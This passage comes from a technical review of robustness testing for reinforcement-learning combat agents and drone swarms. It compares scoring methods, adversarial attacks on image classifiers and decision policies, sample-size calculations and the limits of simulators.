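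The weakness of this measure is that adding weak attackers raises an agent's score even though the agent hasn't changed. If the tester adds ten more attackers and agent A wins 70% of its fights against each, the worst 20% now consists of four attackers, and A's score rises from 37.5% to about 54%. The worst single result should therefore appear beside the average.

Failures can also be dropped before the tester calculates any of these scores. Andam and colleagues summarise the episodes under each attack by their interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters. An agent that collapsed in one episode out of five would look almost the same as one that never did. This makes comparisons between training methods less noisy, but it is a poor way to test a dogfight agent, because the tester wants to find collapses and every loss should count.

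### Variation across conditions

All these scores use a single result for each condition. Engineers also want to know whether an agent's collisions, speed and other behaviour stay steady when conditions change. Li Junwei, Ruan Shulan, Liang Jiaxuan, Liu Yu and He You, of Tsinghua University and the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus, propose a score for this in *Adaptive Fusion-Based Robustness Evaluation Method for Multi-Agent Game Strategies* (2026). Their method is for policies in tasks where several agents cooperate or compete.

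They criticize studies for often tracking only the change in one measure, such as average reward, and neglecting signs of danger or instability such as the number of collisions. They also object that studies choose their own environments and settings, so nobody can compare algorithms fairly across them. The air-combat studies have the same problem, because they use two definitions of a firing position and each team wrote its own opponents.

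Their robustness score starts from a conditional coefficient of variation. The ordinary coefficient is

CV = σ / μ

where μ is the mean of an indicator over all the test conditions and σ its standard deviation. Dividing by the mean removes the units. If an agent's reward averages 400 with a standard deviation of 100, and its speed averages 20 metres per second with a standard deviation of 5, both have a coefficient of 0.25. A tester can then combine the two in one score, which would make no sense with points and metres per second. The abstract does not define the conditional version, but its purpose is the same, to measure how much each indicator fluctuates as the environment changes and to put all the indicators on a common scale.

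### Weighting the indicators

To combine several indicators, a tester has to decide how much weight to give each one. Li, Ruan and colleagues calculate one set of weights from the data and blend it with a second set chosen by experts.

The calculated weights come from α-Rank, a method that Omidshafiei and colleagues published in 2019 for ranking the players of a game. It models a population in which everyone uses the same strategy. Occasionally one member tries a different strategy, which is more likely to take over the population if it does well against the current one. The parameter α, unrelated to the α in CVaR, sets how strongly success affects the chance of taking over. The shares of time that the population spends on each strategy in the long run add up to 1 and form the stationary distribution.

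In the Tsinghua method, the indicators compete instead of players. Each indicator ranks the policies under test, and the game depends on how consistent these rankings are with one another. A standard way to measure the agreement between two rankings is Kendall's rank correlation, which the paper cites:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Five policies make ten pairs, so if two indicators rank eight pairs in the same order and the other two in opposite orders, τ is 0.6. Each indicator's calculated weight comes from the stationary distribution of the game.

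Suppose the calculated weights are 0.45 for reward, 0.45 for win rate and 0.10 for collisions, while the experts' weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. An equal blend would give 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The actual method adjusts the blend rather than fixing it in advance.

Calculated weights protect against experts who choose weights that suit their own algorithm. Agreement with other indicators is also some evidence that an indicator is not just noise. But if the game gives more weight to indicators that agree, as the description suggests, it could reduce the weight of the one that matters most. Reward and win rate usually agree because designers build the reward around winning. Ranking the policies by collisions may give a different order because collisions capture a danger that the other two miss, which is the gap the researchers set out to fill. The experts' weights are then the only protection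 against underweighting collisions, and they bring back the judgement that the calculation was supposed to limit.

### Can a consistently poor agent score well?

A score based on variation can rate an agent highly even if it performs poorly. Agent C wins only 20% of its fights, but its coefficient of variation is 0, the same as B's and better than A's.

Indicators that should be low, such as collisions, cause a worse problem. Suppose a drone has no collisions in four test conditions and one in the fifth. Its mean is 0.2, its standard deviation 0.4 and its coefficient 2. Another drone has 10, 10, 11, 9 and 10 collisions, which gives a coefficient of about 0.06. By this measure the second drone is more than 30 times steadier, even though it collides far more often. The coefficient also penalises an agent for any variation, including unusually good results, and it stops making sense when the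 mean is zero or negative, as it can be for rewards.

It is unclear whether the Tsinghua method avoids these results. The conditional version of the coefficient may contain a correction, but the abstract mentions neither a minimum level of performance nor separate treatment of indicators that should be low. The weights do not solve the problem, because they only set how much each indicator's fluctuation counts, and an agent that is consistently bad on every indicator scores as stable under any weights. The researchers describe the score as a measure of stability, so it should always be reported with the agent's actual performance. A tester could also require a minimum win rate first, or subtract the standard deviation from the mean, which gives 44% for A, 60% for B and 20% for C.

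Li, Ruan and colleagues built environments for competitive and cooperative tasks in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, with many settings that a tester can change. They ran several widely used learning algorithms in these environments and concluded that the score measures stability effectively under different settings and carries over between tasks. The abstract gives no scores for any algorithm, so it is hard to judge how well the score separates good policies from bad ones. A convincing test would be to calculate the score in some conditions and check whether it predicts which policies fail in others. The researchers also propose ways to use the method when moving policies from simulation to real machines.

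The method tests a policy against changes in its environment rather than against an enemy. A policy could perform very steadily across a hundred variations of friction, mass and starting position and still lose every fight against an opponent trained to beat it. The test would not reveal this weakness unless the tester included such opponents among the conditions.

The method can help with the lack of a common benchmark only if other laboratories use it, and they are still developing their own scores. *Intelligent evaluation of the robustness of unmanned swarms in cooperative sensing scenario* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Northwestern Polytechnical University, introduces one for drone swarms under attack. It combines indicators of the swarm, its environment and its results, and a machine-learning model then estimates the robustness and shows how much each indicator contributed. Scores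 on this scale can't be compared with scores on Tsinghua's.

### What a test report should state

No scoring formula is reliable by itself, so readers need enough detail to judge the test behind the score. Zheng and colleagues describe an attacker by its goals, knowledge and capabilities. A report on a dogfight agent should first state whether the attacker had access to the agent's neural network, could only run the agent in a simulator, or had only recordings of its fights.

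The budget should be in physical units, with a separate limit for each quantity and, where possible, for how fast the error can change. A limit in degrees would have made clear what Kong and colleagues' ε of 0.1 meant for a heading. For a trained opponent, the equivalent budget is the number of practice fights it had against the agent.

A test report should list the attackers, including those that failed, along with the range of training settings and how the tester searched it. Andam and colleagues found that earlier studies often left this out. Published code also helps, as when Andam and colleagues found a mistake in the original code for Zhang and colleagues' penalty. Later projects had copied the mistake because they built on that code.

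The more engagements a test includes, the less chance affects the result. With a true win rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way after 100 fights, three after 1,000 and one after 10,000. Published tests of Chinese combat agents range from 32 games to 1,000 fights for each condition. Testers should report wins, draws and losses separately, along with the aircraft and starting positions on each side, and mention if they used the same random numbers for fights with and without the attack.

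Finally, the report should say who built the opponents, whether the agent trained against them, and how it did against each one. Because Feng and colleagues published each of their 12 results, a reader can calculate that the worst three average about 38%.

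## Why a decision model is harder to test than a perception model

A report on a perception model, which labels or locates things in sensor data, can be much shorter than a report on a dogfight agent. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical test. The team, mostly from the National University of Defense Technology, trained a neural network to tell apart container ships, cargo ships, fishing boats and tankers in radar images from the Gaofen-3 satellite. They used about 80% of their 420 labelled images for training and the rest for testing. They then altered the test images in six ways and counted how many ships the network still recognised.

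The score is the network's worst-case accuracy,

ρ = P( f(x + δ(x)) = y )

where x is an image, y its true label, f the network and δ(x) the most damaging change within the budget. Each attack is an attempt to find δ(x).

| Attack | Access to the network | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | White-box | 63% |
| Several-step gradient | White-box | 29% |
| Smallest change (DeepFool) | White-box | 29% |
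| Smallest change (C&W) | White-box | 41% |
| Smallest change, found by querying the network | Black-box | 63% |
| One pixel | Black-box | 80% |

The two gradient attacks could shift each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 86 images, which would make the margin of error about ten points either way. Even so, the procedure is simple, since testers only change labelled examples within a limit and count the errors.

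A decision model is harder to test because it chooses actions in sequence, and this procedure does not carry over to it. Several premises support this claim, but each has exceptions.

### An action has no correct label

Altering a few pixels in an image of a cargo ship doesn't change what the image shows, so the tester still knows the correct label after the attack. A left turn in a dogfight has no fixed label, because it may be right if the opponent flies straight on and wrong if the opponent also turns. Often the only evidence is the result of the fight a minute later. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), in which Lin and colleagues introduced their timed attacks, draws the same distinction. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it produces any wrong class, but an attack on an agent is measured by how much it reduces the agent's reward.

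A tester can get round this by grading actions in a simulator. The tester stops the fight at one decision, plays it out many times from there with each possible action, and compares the average results. Han and colleagues' dogfight agent picks one of eight manoeuvres every second, so grading every decision in a 100-second fight, with 1,000 continuations for each manoeuvre, would take 800,000 simulated fights. The grades would also depend on how both sides played afterwards, so a manoeuvre could be right against one opponent and wrong against another.

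Some tasks do have a best answer. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test*, propose a score for a drone swarm that searches an area for targets. It includes the ratio

R = C / C_best

where C is the total length of the routes the drones flew and C_best the total under the best possible search plan. A perfect search scores 1. This works for targets that don't react. In a fight, the best route depends on what the enemy does next, so nobody can calculate C_best in advance. The lack of a label is therefore mainly a problem of tasks with an opponent, although it also affects long tasks whose best plan is too complicated to calculate.

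### Errors can grow or fade

A classifier handles each image separately, so a wrong label on one has no effect on the next. An agent's action changes everything it observes afterwards. Suppose that each decision multiplies an existing position error by a factor a. After t decisions, an initial error e₀ has become

eₜ = aᵗ e₀

After 100 decisions, an error of one metre grows to about 130 metres if a is 1.05 and shrinks to six millimetres if a is 0.95. Quan and colleagues' agent makes that many decisions in ten seconds. A tester who looked only at the first decision would see almost no difference between the two cases.

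Some errors will grow whatever correction the policy has learned. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), a theoretical study of agents that learn by copying an expert, includes the example

xₜ₊₁ = ξρxₜ + uₜ

where x is the error, u the agent's correction, ρ a number that sets how fast errors grow, and ξ either +1 or −1. The agent does not know which. If its correction is u = kx, each step multiplies the error by ρ + k when ξ is +1 and by −ρ + k when ξ is −1. With ρ = 1.2, choosing k = −1.2 removes the error in one step in the first case and multiplies it by −2.4 at every step in the second. No value of k works for both, so every smooth policy without randomness fails in one of them. More complicated policies can escape the problem. The example proves that a small error can be impossible to contain, but it does not show how often this happens in air combat.

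Many altered actions do no harm, as with Zhang and colleagues' two-legged walker. Lin and colleagues' timed attacks perturbed only the important decisions. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that those attacks still had to perturb about 25% of all steps, and proposes a method intended to succeed with fewer.

Having few critical decisions helps the agent's user but makes testing harder. If only ten of the 2,000 decisions in a long fight are critical, a tester who alters one at random has a 1 in 200 chance of altering a critical one. Counting altered actions, as one would count a perception model's wrong labels, is therefore a poor measure of harm. The attack's strength is also hard to choose. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out that errors cascade through a fight, so an attack of fixed strength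 tends to be either too destructive or too weak to be informative.

Testers can measure whether errors grow. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) does this for policies that choose a series of actions, called a chunk, before observing again. It measures whether a small initial error grows or shrinks during the chunk, and whether the policy suppresses the error when it plans again from a new observation. For a dogfight agent, a tester could alter one command, fly the fight with and without the change under the same random numbers, and plot the distance between the two flight paths. This would identify the situations in which a small error is dangerous, but according to the paper, it would not measure performance.

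### The opponent can do anything its aircraft can

In the ship test, the researchers could specify in advance that a gradient attacker may change any pixel by at most 16 levels. A dogfight opponent has no comparable limit, because it can make any move its aircraft can perform. If it chooses among eight manoeuvres once a second, it has about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences in a 100-second fight, and it can adapt each choice to what the agent has just done.

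Failure is also harder to identify in a decision model. A classifier that mislabels an altered image has made a mistake, but an agent that loses a fight may have flown well from a bad position. Exploitability accounts for this, but only if the tester knows the value of the game.

But perception models face adaptive attackers too. Sun and colleagues describe a contest in which attackers and developers keep responding to each other's methods. In one of their experiments, the attacker altered the same pixel in optical and radar images of the same places, by a different amount in each. The optical classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 31% and the radar classifier's from 81% to 42%. The limit of 16 brightness levels is a convention, and an enemy using paint, netting or a decoy does not have to keep within it. The set of real attacks on a classifier is therefore open-ended as well.

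The laws of physics limit an opponent's thrust, turning load and fuel, and a simulator can enforce these limits. The set of possible opponents is therefore bounded, but it is far too large to list. Testing only small variations on a known opponent, within a small ε, would exclude the unfamiliar tactics that a tester needs to find. An opponent also reacts during an encounter, whereas a pattern painted to fool a perception model stays the same.

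### Strategies can beat one another in a circle

Testers can rank classifiers by their accuracy on the same images, but ranking agents by how often they beat each other assumes that if agent A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play relies on this assumption, and that the assumption fails in games such as rock-paper-scissors, poker and StarCraft.

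The Elo system, which chess federations use, shows what goes wrong with a single ranking. It gives each player a rating R and predicts A's average score against B as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo system, a lead of 241 points corresponds to an 80% win rate. Suppose A beats B in 80% of fights, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. If each pair fights equally often, each agent wins half its fights and all three have the same rating. The formula then predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, which is wrong by 30 percentage points. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) studies this problem with three simulated players of rock-paper-scissors. The players can mostly be ranked when they may choose only rock or scissors, but the ranking breaks down as one comes to favour rock, another paper and the third scissors.

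Air-combat agents sometimes fall into a consistent order. In Chai and colleagues' self-play experiment, each later generation of the agent won most of its fights against every earlier one. This is evidence against a strong cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) within one line of training, but there were only three generations, all from the same method. Cycles are more likely between agents with different styles and similar strength, and Feng and colleagues found styles that countered each other among their 12 contest entries. Some ranking usually remains even so, because a weak agent loses to almost every opponent.

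Classifiers, like agents, do not always have a single ranking, since one may resist gradient attacks and another may resist blurring. Sun and colleagues list two dozen indicators for judging classifiers. But adding a classifier does not change the scores of the existing ones, whereas adding an opponent can change which agent has the best average. The safest remedy is to publish the win rate for every pairing, of which there are 66 with 12 agents.

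### The strongest attack needs training

A weak attack can make any model look robust. If Sun and colleagues had tried only the one-pixel attack, they would have reported an accuracy of 80% instead of 29%. Perception models therefore have this problem too, but a tester can correct for it by computing a several-step gradient attack directly from the classifier and the image. Correcting for it in decision models takes much more work, because a learned attacker has to be trained anew against each agent.

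Andam and colleagues spent about 1,400 processor-hours per agent searching for strong attackers, whereas training each agent took only two to three hours of clock time. Their results probably still overstate the agents' robustness somewhat, because they discarded agents that did badly against 40 attackers, ran the full test on the rest and published the best. Testing the published agents against new attackers, trained after that selection, would give a fairer score.

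The history of the field also supports the premise. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues modelled an adversary that plans for the long run but had no practical way to build one. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* concludes that the early defences were therefore not robust enough against stronger attacks.

Formal bounds can prove robustness without an attacker, and small observations make them easier to compute. Sun and colleagues note that proving robustness takes a lot of computation when the input has many dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while Quan and colleagues' dogfight agent observes 27 and Kong and colleagues' observes 14. Andam and colleagues report that training an agent with Zhang and colleagues' penalty on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, took 2.2 hours, including 0.6 hours to compute the bounds.

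These bounds limit how much one action can change, but a tester wants to know who wins the fight. To work that out from the bounds, the tester would have to follow every action the agent might take through up to 2,000 decisions, and the range of possible positions would usually widen with each one. The known theorems avoid this calculation but give very loose limits.

Andam and colleagues also tried using the theorems during training to limit the share of its reward that an agent could lose under attack. To make this workable, they used recent episodes to estimate the largest reward and left out some terms, and they acknowledge that their agents can exceed the limit. A two-legged walker trained with a 10% limit lost 33% of its score under the most damaging attack. The limit applies to discounted reward, while the score is a total over the whole episode, which may explain part of the gap.

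Decision models are harder to test partly because the field is young. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed that researchers had studied the security of supervised learning well but that of reinforcement learning much less. Shared tools such as *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark, should make strong attacks easier to run, but testers will still need to train an attacker for each agent.

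### How many fights a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a change to an agent has reduced its win rate from 80% to 75%. The usual standard for such a comparison is a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference between equal agents, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. The number of fights for each agent is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

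where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution at these two standards. With 0.80 and 0.75 this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,091

so each agent needs about 1,100 fights.

That number applies to one attacker in one setting. Ten attackers and five sizes of sensor error make 50 combinations, so each agent needs about 55,000 fights in total. If the agents were equally good, two or three of the 50 comparisons would still show a false difference by chance. Lowering the significance level to 0.1% for each comparison prevents most of these, but each agent then needs about 2,400 fights per combination.

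Published tests are often much smaller. Quan and colleagues ran 100 fights per condition, which is enough to reliably distinguish an 80% win rate only from a rate of about 62% or lower. Chai and colleagues flew 64 fights for each pairing, which lowers that threshold to about 58%.

Decision models have an advantage in sample size, because a simulator can produce more fights on demand. Sun and colleagues had only 86 test images, and describe large sets of good labelled data as severely scarce in many security-sensitive fields. Sample size is therefore a reason to criticise small published tests, but a much weaker reason to think decision models are inherently harder to test. It becomes a serious obstacle only with real aircraft, where 1,100 fights at ten a day would take almost four months for one attacker in one setting.

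### Results depend on the simulator

Running more simulated fights reduces random error but not the simulator's own errors. If a simulator overstates an agent's win rate by ten percentage points, the estimate from a million fights will still be about ten points too high, even though its margin of error is less than a tenth of a point.

A trained opponent makes this problem worse because its training rewards exploiting any simulator flaw that helps it win, as in Guo and colleagues' sumo game. A failed attack also doesn't prove that the agent would be safe in the air.

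Perception tests also depend on their data. Sun and colleagues trained another classifier on radar images of vehicles at a single viewing angle of 17 degrees, and they warn that accuracy can drop sharply when test conditions differ from those in training. But those images came from radar observations of real targets, so a held-out image is evidence about the real world even if it covers few conditions. A simulated fight can cover almost any condition, but its results are only as good as the equations and weapon rules behind it.

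Liang and colleagues, who study drone swarms at Air Force Engineering University, repeat a warning from the American military that AI is so opaque that testers can hardly predict how an autonomous system will behave in combat or who will win. In 2020 they found that China had no theory or standards for swarm testing and no common test environment. Research groups built separate environments for particular drones and tasks, which duplicated work and prevented comparison.

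Liang and colleagues' remedy starts with performance indicators for a specific mission and a data set of labelled scenes, both real and simulated, followed by simulation under extreme conditions and then live trials. Labelled scenes suit an algorithm that recognises targets, but it is unclear what the labels would be for an algorithm that chooses manoeuvres. The simulated and live trials suit such an algorithm better, since the researchers insist that testers judge a swarm's abilities as a whole, in motion and against an adversary.

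Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) reviewed swarm testing and still found unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated methods. CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), a standard in force since September 2025, fills part of this gap by covering verification testing.

Other researchers are trying to connect simulation with real trials. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Testing Architecture of Intelligent Unmanned Systems Based on Parallel Battlefields*, propose a closed loop in which a virtual and a physical battlefield drive each other. They analyse whether the design is feasible, but their abstract reports no trials. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) uses surrogate models, approximate stand-ins for the system under test, to find failures with few real-world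 interactions, and reports doing so more efficiently than conventional surrogate methods. Such a method could help choose which few fights to fly with a real combat aircraft. It would still need real results to correct the surrogate, and the public literature on Chinese combat agents contains very few.

### One team's tests of a classifier and a decision system

One Chinese team has published assessment methods for both perception and decision models, in neighbouring chapters of the same conference volume. In *Generalization and Robustness Evaluation Method for Target Classification*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) assess a neural network that classifies targets for air combat. They build the assessment around data, algorithm and platform, and distinguish black-box from white-box evaluation. The same team's *Autonomous Ability Evaluation Method for Intelligent Decision System Based on Machine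 Learning* (2025) covers decision systems with airborne uses. Its software has separate modules for generating test cases, scoring generalisation and scoring robustness.

Both papers use the same main criteria, robustness and generalisation, which usually means performance on new cases. Both abstracts describe a data-driven assessment, but only the one on decision systems mentions a module to generate test cases. That fits the argument that a decision model has no ready-made set of labelled examples. The abstracts are short and give no scores, so the difference could also be one of emphasis.

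Using the same two criteria lets a developer apply one framework to a whole aircraft system, but it risks testing decisions in ways suited to perception. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), from a Chinese ordnance-industry centre and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, propose indicators of this general kind in *Robustness Testing Methods and Applications for Deep Neural Network Models*. These measure how stable a network remains under disturbances such as noise and how much its performance fluctuates.

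As with the Tsinghua score, a system could get steady results on such indicators and still lose to a trained opponent. Neither of the Yang team's abstracts mentions an opponent that adapts. The test-case module would be the natural place to add one, if it could train an opponent against the system under test as well as generate situations for it.
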